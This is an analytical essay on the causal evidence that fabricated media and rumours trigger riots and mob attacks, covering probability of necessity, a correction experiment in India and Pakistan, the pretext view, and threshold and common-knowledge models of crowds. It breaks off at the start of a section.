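# The causal evidence that fabricated media triggers collective violence

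## The claim under test and how a cause is established

Fabricated media is text, audio, images or video that presents invented events or words as real, whatever tool produced it. It often circulates shortly before a riot or mob attack, and scholars disagree about what it contributes. Some think a false story can set off violence that would not otherwise have happened. Others think the violence is already likely, and the story only gives people a time and place for it, or an excuse.

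The question drew wider attention once software could produce convincing recordings of real people. *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2018) described recordings in which real people appear to say or do things they never did, and warned that these would spread quickly and become harder to detect. In 2019 the security analyst Clint Watts told a committee of the US House of Representatives that deepfakes might incite "physical mobilisations under false pretences" and outbreaks of violence, according to The Business Standard's *Deepfake videos could 'spark' violent social unrest*. Watts was making a forecast, and the precedent he offered was a series of false WhatsApp messages in India.

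Bhavnani, Findley and Kuklinski (2009) write in *Rumor dynamics in ethnic violence* that most scholars believe rumours spark ethnic violence. But MediaWell's *Why We Fight for Fractured Truths* (2025), a research review from the US Social Science Research Council, found studies divided over whether false information causes violence directly or amplifies existing tensions.

### Fakes, recycled footage, rumours and riots

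People use the word "fake" for several things. Recycled footage is genuine footage passed off as showing another place, time or group. Synthetic media is image, audio, video or text made or altered with AI. *Fake footage of French riots spreads online*, a fact check by Lee and Summers for Australian Associated Press, found AI-made clips circulating alongside old pictures unrelated to France after rioting in Paris and other French cities in October 2026.

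Synthetic media are not always fabricated in the sense above. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, discuss an AI-made picture of Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, in American custody. US forces really had detained Maduro, so anyone who acted on the picture would probably have acted the same way on a genuine photograph.

A rumour is an unverified claim that passes from person to person, and it may turn out to be true. Many writers separate misinformation, which people spread believing it, from disinformation, which people spread knowing it to be false. The difference matters more for assigning blame than for explaining a crowd's actions, because people in the crowd may not know where a story began.

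Collective violence is violence by a group acting together against people or property. A mob attack is violence by a crowd against particular people it accuses of a wrong. A riot is wider disorder, often directed at a whole group, the police or property. The political scientist Donald Horowitz studies one severe form, the deadly ethnic riot, in which civilians of one ethnic group launch a sudden, intense and lethal attack on civilians of another, choosing victims for their ethnicity. This definition comes from *Lethal Ethnic Riots*, the United States Institute of Peace's account of talks that Horowitz and Ashutosh Varshney gave in 2002.

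A false accusation against one person can lead fairly directly to a mob attack on that person. For it to lead to a riot, people must also blame everyone of the same origin, which Horowitz attributes to antipathy that existed before the accusation. The precipitating event is the incident, real or invented, that comes just before the violence and that people give as the reason for it.

### The threat model as a chain

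The fear that a convincing fake will start a riot rests on a sequence of steps, each of which can fail:

1. Someone makes a fake, or relabels old footage.
2. It reaches enough people in a place where they could act together.
3. Those people believe it, or use it without caring much whether it is true.
4. Enough of them gather at the same place and time.
5. Nobody stops them: the police are absent, late or unwilling, and no local figure talks the crowd down.
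6. The crowd attacks people or property.

The chance that a given fake ends in violence is the product of the chances of each step, given that the steps before it have happened. Suppose, for illustration, that once a fake exists, each of the five later steps follows half the time. The chance of violence is then one in thirty-two. Improving any one step also has a limited effect. If half the people who see a crude fake already believe it, a perfect fake can at most double the number of believers, and it doesn't make gathering a crowd any easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, notes that the second step, getting content in front of people, often costs more than producing it.

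Cunliffe-Jones uses a similar test of harm. Fact-checkers ask whether a claim creates a substantially false understanding, whether enough people believe it to produce a given consequence, and whether those people have the capacity and motive to act. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact applied the test to 112 items involving confirmed or suspected use of AI, all of which the charity had checked between January 2025 and March 2026. They found that 66 had little or no potential for specific harm. Of these, 17 were wrong only in a minor detail, 19 concerned something of no consequence, and the evidence suggested that too few people believed another 24. The people who believed the remaining six lacked the means or motive to act.

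The remaining 46 had the potential to cause at least one of eight kinds of harm, only one of which was unrest or vigilante violence. The sample also over-represents potentially harmful claims, because fact-checkers pick claims that look worth checking. The ratings cover only potential harm, and Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues say further research would have to establish whether any of the harms took place.

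A false story can also lead to violence when the police believe it and act on it. In April 2015, shortly after the funeral of Freddie Gray, a rumour of a "purge", a surge of lawlessness against the police, spread among high-school students in Baltimore. Between 75 and 100 students arrived at a shopping mall that is also a transport hub for nearby schools, and found dozens of officers in riot gear. Students threw bottles and rocks, and the fighting spread into the side streets. CityLab (2015), in an article on half a century of rumours and unrest in American cities, judged that the police response did more to escalate the violence than the rumour itself. If that is right, the rumour contributed to the violence mainly through its effect on the police.

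### Three roles a false story can play

In a hypothetical case, a fabricated photograph spreads through a town on a Friday afternoon. It appears to show a child tied up in the storeroom of a bakery whose owners belong to an immigrant minority. By ten that night a crowd of two hundred has burned the bakery and two shops beside it.

In one version of the town, nobody had planned any violence. Without the photograph, the two hundred people would have spent the evening at home, and the shops would still be standing at the end of the year. The photograph has an instigating role because it produces violence that would not otherwise have occurred.

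In another version, several dozen young men had wanted for months to attack the minority's shops, but none of them knew how many others would come, or when. The photograph coordinated them, because they learned a place from it, could guess an hour, and could assume that the others had seen it too. Without it, the attack might have come a month later, in another street, with fewer people, or after some other cue.

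In a third version, the ringleaders had bought petrol on Wednesday and had already chosen Friday to burn the shops. They use the photograph to justify the attack to the neighbours, to the police and perhaps to themselves. Without it, the same shops would burn on the same night.

A reporter who arrived on Saturday would find much the same evidence in each version: a photograph at four, a fire at ten, and men in custody who say they did it for the child. The versions differ partly in what happened before the photograph, such as Wednesday's petrol, and partly in what would have happened without it, which nobody can record. A real crowd may also contain all three sorts of people.

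The example makes the line between instigating and justifying look cleaner than it is. Horowitz observes that rumours of aggression by the target group are nearly universal before deadly ethnic riots, and that they often describe exactly what the crowd is about to do. Before riots in Sri Lanka and northern Nigeria, people spoke of an enemy army on the march when no such army had mobilised. Such rumours look like excuses prepared in advance. Yet Horowitz also lists a strong sense of justification among the four conditions that together best explain these riots, along with hostility between the groups, anger at some event, and a belief that the risks of taking part are low. If a crowd will not kill without feeling justified, a story that supplies the feeling instigates the violence when nothing else would have supplied it, but not when another story would have served as well.

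### Why "the rumour came first" does not settle it

A claim that a false story caused a riot is a claim about what would have happened in the same place without the story. The story must at least have come before the riot, which rules out some stories as causes. The French fakes of October 2026 spread after days of unrest, so they cannot have started it, though they could have prolonged it. But a story can come first and still have no effect, most obviously when one underlying condition produces both the story and the violence.

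The Watts uprising in Los Angeles shows how hard it is to isolate a rumour's effect. On 11 August 1965 a white highway patrolman arrested a young black man, Marquette Fry, for drunk driving. A crowd gathered, onlookers threw bottles and rocks, and the police beat Fry and others. Word then spread that officers had beaten Fry's pregnant girlfriend. According to CityLab, this was false and probably arose from the arrest of an unconnected woman who was wearing something like a maternity smock. Six days of violence followed, and thirty-four people died. Without the rumour, the neighbourhood would still have seen the police beat a man in the street. Terry Ann Knopf, who wrote a book on rumours and race riots, told CityLab that rumours are a symptom of the underlying causes of racial violence and not really a cause themselves. That is a strong explanation of how Watts began, but it leaves open whether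 the rumour fed the anger and made the violence longer or deadlier.

*Urban Riots*, an encyclopedia entry, distinguishes the grievances underlying a riot from its proximate cause, and says that people can almost always identify a proximate cause afterwards. If investigators find a triggering event behind nearly every riot, finding one behind a particular riot is weak evidence that it mattered.

The same trigger can also produce very different responses. In December 1992 Hindu militants destroyed a mosque in Ayodhya, in northern India, and an estimated 200 to 300 million people watched on television. Some Indian cities rioted and others stayed calm. This event was real, but the lesson also applies to fabricated ones, and Varshney concludes that one must look at the local mechanisms that contain unrest or let it spread. Strictly, this is evidence that the trigger was not sufficient for a riot.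 It does not show that the trigger was unnecessary in the cities that rioted, so the calm in other cities is no reason to rule it out as a cause.

### The probability of necessity

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the probability of necessity as the probability that an event would not have occurred without its suspected cause, given that both occurred. Among towns where a false story circulated and violence followed, the probability of necessity is the share that would have stayed peaceful without the story.

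Call the rate of violence among places where the story circulated p1, and the rate among places where it did not p0. Then, under two assumptions,

PN = (p1 − p0) / p1

The numerator is the extra violence in places with the story. Dividing by p1 gives that extra as a share of all the violence there. Suppose false stories circulate in 200 towns and 6 of them see violence, while 8 of 800 other towns do.

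| | Towns | Towns with violence | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False story circulated | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| No false story | 800 | 8 | 1% |

The naive answer is (3 − 1) / 3, or two thirds, which would mean that four of the six violent towns would have stayed peaceful without the story.

The calculation depends first on the absence of confounding. The 800 towns must be a fair guide to what would have happened in the 200 without the story, so nothing that makes violence more likely may also have made the story more likely. This is hard to believe for rumours, because stories about a hated minority start and spread most easily where people already hate it. If the 200 towns were already tense, and 2.5% of them would have seen violence anyway, the share of riots caused by the stories falls to (3 − 2.5) / 3, or one of the six.

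Tian and Pearl give the general correction, which adds a term to the naive figure. The numerator of this term is the observed rate of violence in places without the story, minus the rate that all places together would have had if the story had never existed. The denominator is the share of all places that had both the story and violence. In the example, 13 of the 1,000 towns (the 8, plus 5 of the tense ones), or 1.3%, would have been violent if the stories had never existed. The term is therefore (1 − 1.3) / 0.6, or minus one half, and adding it to the naive two thirds again gives one sixth.

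The baseline in the tense towns is only two and a half times that of the others, and some real differences are much larger. Varshney's team found that eight Indian cities, with only 6% of the country's population, accounted for 46% of all deaths in Hindu–Muslim riots between 1950 and 1995. A researcher who compared violence after rumours in those eight cities with violence in places without rumours would blame the rumours for a good deal of violence that was due to existing differences between the cities and those places.

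Besides no confounding, the formula requires what epidemiologists call no prevention, meaning that the story never prevented violence. This assumption can also fail, because a rumour of an attack may bring the police out early or keep frightened people indoors. Suppose the story prevented riots in two of the five tense towns that would otherwise have had them. Then only three of the six riots would have happened anyway, the stories caused the other three, and the probability of necessity is one half, although the totals are the same. In the extreme case, the stories prevented all five riots that would otherwise have happened and caused all six that did. Without the no-prevention assumption, the same data are therefore compatible with any probability of necessity from one sixth to one.

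Courts have sometimes used a rule of thumb from the same algebra. If exposure more than doubles the risk, and there is no confounding, then the exposure was more likely than not necessary for any given case. The naive figures give a ratio of 3, since the risk rises from 1% to 3%, but with the tense towns' own baseline the ratio is 1.2, which is below the threshold of 2.

Small numbers and the choice of time window both make it harder to establish a cause. With a baseline of 2.5%, 200 towns would produce six or more riots by chance more than a third of the time, so one riot above the expected five is weak evidence of an effect. The time window matters because a coordinating story may bring forward to Friday an attack that would have happened within the month. A count of violence in the week after the story would then show that the story was probably necessary, while a count over a year might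 show that it made no difference. Both findings are correct for the period they cover, so a claim that a fake "caused" a riot is incomplete without a time window.

### Lists that start from riots

Most people encounter the evidence as a list of riots rather than a table of 1,000 towns. Choosing cases because the outcome occurred is called selection on the outcome, and it removes the rows that the calculation needs. In the example, a casebook of riots would have fourteen entries, six of them preceded by a false story. Its author could truthfully write that false stories preceded 43% of riots. But the book would omit the 194 towns where a story circulated and no riot followed, so readers could not learn from it that the chance of violence after a story was 3%. A casebook limited to riots that followed false stories would have only six entries, because it would also omit the eight riots that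 occurred without one.

According to CityLab, a 1960s US government report found that rumours helped incite 65% of the period's race riots. That figure covers only riots, so to learn whether rumours raised the risk, one would also need to know how often similar rumours spread in cities that stayed calm. If the answer were also 65%, the figure would be no evidence that rumours mattered.

Collections of harm from AI fakes have the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most evidence of harm from fake content comes from incident databases rather than systematic measurement. A fake that nobody acted on is unlikely to be recorded in such a database, and victims hesitate to report some harms, such as fraud. The databases can therefore exaggerate how dangerous a typical fake is and still undercount the total damage.

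The MediaWell review also shows how the selection of cases shapes explanations. It identifies four conditions that foster political violence: polarised identities, a group's sense of lost status, violent rhetoric from politicians, and widespread misinformation. These conditions are plausible, but the review's cases are mostly places where violence occurred, such as India, with its mob violence, and Brazil, where a crowd stormed Congress. Many peaceful democracies also have polarised voters and a great deal of false political news. Horowitz's book on ethnic riots partly addresses this problem by including about 50 control cases, where a riot might have occurred but did not, alongside 150 episodes of violence.

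### What each kind of study can show

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to see either a false story or something harmless, then ask what they believe and what they would approve of. Random assignment prevents confounding because, on average, the two groups differ only in what they saw. The method is good for testing the third step of the chain, but people's survey answers may not predict whether they would join a crowd, and researchers cannot responsibly test that by releasing an inflammatory fake into a tense town. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same limitation in research on AI persuasion, where laboratory studies generally measure agreement with a statement before and after exposure, and evidence from real settings remains limited.

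A natural experiment is a study in which chance or circumstance, not the researcher, decides who is exposed, as when hills in Rwanda determined which villages could hear a radio station that broadcast hatred. It can measure real violence across many places, so it comes closest to giving a credible estimate of p0. The circumstance must be unrelated to prior tension, and there must be little spillover, meaning effects on places that were not exposed. If rioters from exposed towns set off violence in unexposed neighbours, the estimate of p0 will be too high and the estimated effect too small. These studies also usually compare places by their access to a station or platform, with everything it carries, and rarely by their exposure to one false story.

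Process tracing reconstructs a single case hour by hour, including who saw the story and when, when people agreed to meet, who bought what, and where the police were. The English riots of 2024, which followed a false report about the Southport killings, suit this method because much of the talk took place online in timestamped messages. A good reconstruction can rule out some explanations. For example, if a crowd was already gathering when a fabricated photograph appeared, the photograph did not start the gathering. But a reconstruction cannot show what would have happened without the photograph, and participants have good reason to give accounts that justify their actions.

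Bhavnani and colleagues argued that observation cannot easily show whether violent rumours normally survive or do so only under certain conditions, so they built a computer model of group members and leaders who pass rumours on. In the model, these rumours could spread without leaders, but they survived best when leaders held extreme beliefs. Such a model can show that a mechanism is possible, but not, on its own, how often it operates.

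Even a perfect estimate of the average effect would not establish what caused a particular riot. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, illustrate the difference with an example. Whether an aspirin would help Ann's headache is a question about the effects of a cause, which trials can answer. If she has already taken an aspirin and felt better, whether the aspirin was responsible is a question about the cause of an effect, and data on groups bear on it only indirectly. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) makes the same distinction for the claim that social media explains the decline in teenagers' mental health, and suggests that for now such attributions of past trends may be best judged informally.

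If the stories never prevented violence, the 200 towns fall into three types: 194 that would have stayed quiet with or without a story, five that would have rioted with or without one, and one that rioted because of it. *Probability of Root Cause* (2026) argues that an outcome should not be attributed to a cause in cases where changing the cause would not have changed the outcome, however strong the link in the population as a whole. The average effect here is half a percentage point because a story made the difference in one town out of 200, not because each town's risk rose by half a point. The statistics alone cannot identify that town.

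*Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) notes that information about the cases from before the exposure can narrow the possible range for the probability of necessity. For a riot, this information includes the town's record of earlier violence, the state of its police force, and whether anyone had already bought petrol.

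## From seeing a false story to condoning violence

A person who sees a false story may believe it, and may then come to think that the accused deserve violence. Most people who think this never attack anyone, but their approval matters because a government that depends on majority support may hesitate to punish a mob the majority excuses. Badrinathan, Chauchard and Siddiqui (2024) provide the most direct evidence on belief and approval in *Misinformation and Support for Vigilantism*, for which they questioned 3,300 people in India and Pakistan about mob attacks that followed rumours.

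### The experiment in Punjab and Uttar Pradesh

Between September and November 2022, interviewers visited 1,500 people at home in Punjab, Pakistan, and 1,800 in western Uttar Pradesh, India. The Indian interviews took place in three districts with a recent record of mob violence and included only Hindus, because the victims of such violence in India are disproportionately Muslim. In Pakistan, most respondents were Sunni Muslims.

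Each person listened through headphones to three short newscasts. In each one, a newsreader described a rumour on social media about a crime, and then an attack by a mob that had heard the rumour. The Indian rumours were that a Muslim man had abducted a Hindu woman to marry and convert her, that someone was illegally transporting beef, and that Muslims were deliberately spreading Covid-19. The Pakistani rumours were that a man had posted blasphemy on Facebook, burned a Quran or torn down religious posters. The researchers had written the newscasts based on real incidents, and the interviewers explained this at the end.

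The researchers varied three features of the newscasts at random. The main one was a correction, which about half the newscasts included. In it, the newsreader said that reporters from several television channels had spent a month on the story, interviewed police, eyewitnesses and neighbours, and found the rumour baseless. Separately, a third of the newscasts reported that the police had investigated the alleged crime, a third reported that they had arrested the mob, and a third did not mention the police. In one story per country, some respondents also saw a real tweet in which Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, or Imran Khan, Pakistan's former prime minister, condemned people who take the law into their own hands.

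After each newscast, the interviewers asked how accurate the rumour was. They then measured approval of the attack in three ways: how strongly the respondent supported the attackers, how strongly the respondent's neighbours would support them (both on a scale of 1 to 10), and whether the mob should be punished (on a scale of 1 to 4).

A conjoint experiment varies several features of a story at once. *Misinformation and Anti-Minority Vigilantism* (Badrinathan, Chauchard and Siddiqui, 2022), a registration from two years earlier, describes a conjoint experiment with the same countries, audio method and features. It is apparently the plan for this study, so it is not separate evidence.

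### How far approval fell

The correction lowered belief in all six rumours. On average it also lowered approval of the attacks, by 8–10% in India and 17–19% in Pakistan. These percentages are falls in an average score relative to people who heard no correction, not the share of people who changed their minds. The appendix to *Misinformation and Support for Vigilantism* contains enough detail to work this out for respondents' own approval.

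| Own approval of the attack, on a scale of 1 to 10 | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Average without a correction | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Fall with a correction | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Fall as a share of the average | 9% | 19% |
| Fall in standard deviations | 0.13 | 0.30 |

The correction lowered the score by a little under half a point in both countries. The percentage fall is twice as large in Pakistan mainly because Pakistanis approved less to begin with. Pakistani answers also varied less from person to person, so the same fall is larger in standard deviations. For the approval people attributed to their neighbours, the same calculation gives a fall of about 8% in India and 15% in Pakistan. The Pakistani figure is a little below the published range.

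Average approval can fall by 0.43 because nearly everyone became slightly less approving, or because one respondent in twenty went from full support to none while the others stayed the same. The averages don't show whether the keenest supporters changed their views at all, which matters for predicting violence because a mob needs only a small minority of a town. In the Indian data, about a fifth of the answers on respondents' own approval are also missing, although almost everyone answered the question about whether the rumour was true. Badrinathan and colleagues filled the gaps with statistical estimates and got the same results.

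Support for punishing the mob rose by only 0.06 points in India and 0.17 in Pakistan. The averages were already above 3 out of 4, so they had limited room to rise.

Trust in the minority was low in both countries, but the correction worked about as well on people with little trust as on people with more. Badrinathan and colleagues had expected distrustful people to resist it, as studies of American partisans often find. In one appendix check, however, the correction lowered Indian respondents' own approval more among those who were comfortable having Muslim friends. That result is barely statistically significant and is one of several such checks, so it may be due to chance.

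The beef rumour was the only case in the experiment where approval of the attack did not depend on whether the accusation was true. Respondents who heard that the rumour was baseless believed it less, but they approved of the attack as much as before. Respondents also approved more of this attack than of the other two from the start. Many Hindus regard cows as sacred, Indian cow protection laws go back to 1955, and the issue has close ties to the ruling Hindu nationalist party.

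Khan's tweet lowered approval of the violence in Pakistan, where opinion of him was divided. Modi's had no effect in India, where more than half the respondents rated him 100 out of 100. Badrinathan and colleagues suspect that Modi's supporters did not think he meant it. But his tweet accompanied only the beef story, and the correction of that story had also failed, so the result may be due more to the subject of beef than to Modi.

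News about the police made no difference to approval across the whole sample. In the appendix, however, among Indians who heard no correction, news that the police had arrested the mob lowered approval by 0.40 points, about as much as the correction did. In Pakistan the fall was 0.16 points, too small to distinguish from chance. At least in India, then, news of an arrest may partly substitute for a correction when none is available.

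### From removing a rumour to spreading one

The experiment shows how much approval of an attack depends on believing the accusation. It cannot show how much approval the rumours created, because every respondent heard a rumour, leaving no comparison group that heard only about an attack.

The conclusion that false stories create approval of violence assumes that gaining a false belief raises approval about as much as losing it lowers approval. The correction may have lowered approval by more than the rumour would have raised it. It was deliberately thorough, established that the victim was innocent, and ended with the newsreader blaming the violence on false information, which comes close to saying that the attack was wrong. Badrinathan and colleagues accept that it may have worked partly by changing people's sense of what is legitimate. On the other hand, the rumours were weaker than many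 real ones, because respondents heard a newsreader mention them in a sentence or two, about an unnamed place. A video forwarded by a cousin might affect people much more.

Some respondents may also have given the answer they thought the interviewer wanted. Badrinathan and colleagues doubt this for two reasons. Respondents readily admitted to prejudice, and people hearing a correction for the second time, who might have guessed the purpose, answered much like the others. It is unknown whether the effect lasted, because the questions came immediately after each newscast.

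A harder problem for all survey experiments is that people who approve of violence may not take part in it. Badrinathan and colleagues did not ask whether respondents had joined an attack, because that would have meant asking them to confess to a crime. Their respondents judged a past event from home, after a correction that took reporters a month to produce, whereas a crowd may gather within hours. Badrinathan and colleagues say their design cannot show whether rumours lead people to support or commit violence, or only give them a pretext for it.

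### The argument that stories justify and do not persuade

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier has developed the most systematic case for the pretext view, though most of it concerns false beliefs in general. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier argues that people are hard to fool and that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion fail. He set out the argument's premises in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin.

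People check what they hear against what they already think, and they reject claims that clash with their views unless a good argument or a trusted person supports them. A message from a stranger therefore convinces mainly those who were already close to believing it. Mercier adds, in Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we’ve been misinformed about misinformation*, that committed partisans who have already made up their minds account for 80 to 90% of the misinformation consumed online.

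Mercier also distinguishes intuitive from reflective beliefs. Intuitive beliefs come from perception or simple testimony, and people act on them. People can hold reflective beliefs just as confidently, but these have little connection with behaviour. An employee who sees the boss shredding documents will probably be afraid and keep quiet. Someone who believes that the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 will often say so in public, without seeming to fear retaliation.

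The last premise is that behaviour often comes before the belief that supposedly explains it. Converts tend to join a religious group for its company and adopt its doctrines later. Mercier told Wiblin that about a third of the world's cultures have practised bloodletting, many without ever hearing of Galen, the Roman-era physician whose theories are usually used to explain why European doctors bled their patients. In *Do Cultural Misbeliefs Cause Costly Behavior?* (2022), Mercier and Sacha Altay argue that because different cultures use different false beliefs to justify similar behaviour, the beliefs are probably secondary.

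The rumours in the India–Pakistan experiment fit that pattern quite well. Crowds in Uttar Pradesh have attacked people over beef and marriages, and crowds in Punjab have attacked people over Qurans and posters. If such different accusations precede similar attacks, each accusation may be replaceable by another.

Other writers have reached similar conclusions. *Rumor, Trust and Civil Society* describes rumour as a way to express a value as though it were a fact. Someone who would hesitate to call an ethnic group criminal can repeat a story about a crime and claim only to be passing it on. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, quoted in UnHerd's *Morgan McSweeney's plan for the far right* (2024), says that people who are already outraged more readily accept rumours that justify their outrage.

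Evidence can matter little to people who have already decided who is guilty. In 1144 a twelve-year-old boy was found dead in Norwich, England, and townspeople accused the local Jews of a mock crucifixion. The body had nail marks in only one hand and one foot. The accusers treated the missing wounds as further proof, claiming that the Jews had left the crucifixion incomplete to hide what they had done. Mercier (2019), in *Blatant bias and blood libel*, uses this story as an example of bias, and concedes that such reasoning can have disastrous practical results when nobody challenges it. A justification that nobody challenges may allow an attack to go ahead.

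### What the correction result does to this argument

Mercier told Wiblin that people who did not reach a belief through careful argument will not leave it that way either. This suggests a test for mob violence. If an accusation is only an excuse, showing that it is false should not change approval of the attack. Approval did not change after the beef rumour was corrected, but it fell after the other rumours were corrected. The strong pretext view, that the truth of the story is irrelevant to approval, is therefore wrong for those other rumours, at least for the average person.

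The result is consistent with much of Mercier's account. He holds that people change their minds when they get good evidence from sources they trust, and a month's investigation by several news channels is evidence of that sort. He also points out that only about two of the many experiments on corrections have found people moving away from the correction. Badrinathan and colleagues found that the change went beyond belief, whereas earlier research had mostly found that corrections alter what people think is true without altering their related attitudes.

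The size of the change is also consistent with the pretext view. The approval scale starts at 1, so the Indian average of 4.9 is 3.9 points above the minimum. The correction removed about a ninth of that gap in India and about a third of the equivalent gap in Pakistan. Indian respondents who heard that the accusation was false still rated their approval of the attack at about 4.5 out of 10 on average. Some presumably did not believe the reporters, and others approved anyway, but the published averages do not separate the two groups.

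A defender of the pretext view can also reply that another story would soon replace the one the reporters debunked. The questions covered only the attack in the newscast, so we can't tell from them whether people became less willing to excuse the next one. There is some evidence that corrections carry over to other false stories. In *Religious Messaging Against Covid-19 Misinformation*, an experiment in India, people who heard a correction of the claim that traditional Ayurvedic medicine cures Covid-19 also became better at spotting other falsehoods. But rumours about minorities may be harder to correct than rumours about medicine. In American University's *How Does Misinformation Impact Support for Vigilante Violence?*, Badrinathan notes that many of them rest on stereotypes, which are much harder to debunk than a specific claim. As an example, she cites JD Vance's suggestion that the false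 story about Haitian immigrants eating pets in Springfield, Ohio, pointed to a larger truth even if nobody had verified it.

Approving of violence in a survey has no consequences for the respondent, so the approval may be a reflective belief that people do not act on. This is a fair criticism of the experiment, but a less convincing reason to think rumours are harmless. The standard examples of reflective beliefs are remote claims, such as a CIA plot, that give the believer nothing obvious to do. The warnings about child kidnappers that preceded mob killings in India were about strangers nearby, and often came from people the recipient knew. Mercier counts simple testimony from trusted people as a source of intuitive beliefs, so by his distinction the most dangerous rumours may be among the beliefs people do act on.

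On balance, the experiment supports the view that believing a specific accusation modestly increases approval of violence. Approval seems to depend on that belief more where people are less committed to the cause, and hardly at all where the cause has become a matter of political identity. A convincing fake would therefore be most useful for winning over the hesitant, and least needed to persuade the people most likely to lead an attack.

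### Hateful media and measured behaviour

Researchers have measured attitudes far more often than acts. The meta-analysis *Media influences on ethnic majority attitudes toward ethnic minorities* pools 1,587 estimates from 155 articles, all about what members of a majority think of minorities. Even experiments concerned with violence often measure only opinions. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) used AI to correct conspiracy theories about a political assassination, and included questions on political violence because such theories could plausibly increase support for it. American respondents rated from 0 to 100 how justified their own side was in using violence, threatening the other side's leaders or frightening its supporters online.

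Reviews of exposure to hateful media come closer to the question, though hateful content need not be false. A slur makes no factual claim, and an accurate crime report can be used to stir up hatred. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) combined 101 effect estimates from 55 studies, covering 43 outcomes. With an average of just over two estimates per outcome, it provides much more evidence about hateful media in general than about any one consequence. According to Mad in America's *Hate Goes Viral*, the review found a significant negative impact on individuals and groups, but there is no clear consensus about specific effects on the wider population.

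*What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?*, a review that does include behaviour, found that media exposure had only a small association with extremist attitudes compared with other known risk factors. Exposure to radical content online, however, had a relatively large association with extremist behaviour. If the content caused the behaviour, it apparently did so without changing attitudes much, which would count against any theory in which people come to approve of violence before they commit it. A simpler explanation is that people already moving towards violence look for such material, and the review counts active as well as passive exposure. The same confounding makes rumours look more dangerous in towns that were already tense. The reviewers rate the quality of the evidence as low and ask for stronger study designs.

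The newscast experiment and these reviews provide little evidence about slow effects. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues note that studies following people's media exposure over time are rare and difficult, but that the published ones support the idea that repeated exposure can contribute to long-term changes in attitude. If so, a rumour might serve only to justify an attack on the night it happens, while years of earlier false stories had helped create the hostility behind it. An experiment in which participants see one rumour corrected and are asked about one attack would miss that long-term effect.

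## How a message gathers a crowd

A false story can draw a crowd without changing anyone's opinion of the people it accuses. Someone who would throw a stone as one of two hundred people may never throw one alone, so he needs the message to give him some assurance that the others will act too. Survey experiments on belief and approval don't measure this effect, because each respondent answers alone and nothing depends on what the others do.

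### One person's threshold

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave each member of a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must already be taking part before that person joins. At that number, the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs for that person, so the threshold reflects more than opinion. Two neighbours may hate the same family equally, but the one with a job to lose will wait for a bigger crowd.

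In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person joins a riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

Now suppose the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody will join a lone rioter, so the riot ends with one person. The average threshold in the square has risen from 49.50 to 49.51.

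Let F(x) be the number of people whose threshold is x or lower. If x people are rioting now, F(x) will be rioting a moment later, and the crowd stops growing when F(x) = x. In the first square, F(x) is always one more than x until everyone has joined. In the second, F(1) = 1, so the crowd stops at one. But F(x) is the same in both squares from x = 2 upward, so a second rioter, whatever brought him out, would take the crowd to 100. The second square therefore has two stable outcomes, one rioter or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling reached a similar result with his models of critical mass, according to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*.

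If a fabricated photograph makes one of the two people with threshold 2 slightly angrier, so that his threshold falls to 1, all 100 people in the second square riot. The same photograph changes nothing in the first square, where everyone riots anyway, or in a square where everyone but the first rioter is waiting for at least five others. A false story can therefore cause a riot in one town and still have a weak effect on average, if few towns are so finely balanced. A survey of feeling in the second square would probably detect no change, because only one person in a hundred became angrier, and only slightly.

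Real people behave less predictably than this, which affects how often a fake is decisive. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour can make the outcome less sensitive to who happens to be in the crowd. Suppose each of the 99 bystanders in the second square has a 1% chance of joining on impulse. The chance that at least one does is 63%, and one is enough to start the riot. Most such crowds would then have rioted without the photograph, which lowers its probability of necessity.

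### Why it matters that others have seen it

People at home can't count the rioters as people in a square can, so they have to guess who will turn up, and a message can change their guess.

Suppose ten men in a village would each like to attack a certain house, provided at least seven of them go. Each man's payoff is 1 if he goes with a big enough crowd, −4 if he joins a smaller one and is arrested, and 0 if he stays home. If he puts the chance of a big enough crowd at p, his expected payoff from going is p − 4(1 − p), which is above zero only when p is more than 80%.

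An inflammatory photograph then reaches the village by private message, and each man independently has a 50% chance of receiving it. A man who receives it needs at least six of the other nine to have it too. The chance of that is 130 in 512, or about 25%, so he stays at home even if everyone else who has it means to go. Even if the photograph happened to reach all ten men, they would all stay at home, because none of them would know that the others had it.

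Suppose instead that someone shows the photograph on a screen in the market square, in front of all ten men. The screen works on only half of market days, so each man is no more likely to see the photograph than before. But a man who sees it also sees the other nine looking at it, and he goes if he expects them to go.

The photograph and the men's feelings are the same in both cases, but the screen adds common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. The political scientist Michael Chwe argues that public ceremonies and broadcasts help people act together by creating common knowledge. Common knowledge would also have repaired the broken chain in Granovetter's second square. If all 100 people had known one another's thresholds, they could have seen that they were all willing to riot together, and the riot would not have depended on someone being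 willing to join second.

Common knowledge makes the attack possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each man expects the others to stay at home, staying at home is still his best choice. The men also need a shared idea of what the photograph is a cue to do, which they may get from a caption that gives a time or from the memory of an earlier attack.

Someone who thinks a photograph is fake may still join a crowd if he expects others to. A crude fake can therefore gather a crowd if enough people think others believe it or will act on it. Making the image more realistic adds little to this effect. Posting it where people can see how many others have viewed it probably draws a larger crowd than sending it privately to the same number of people.

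### When something else would have served

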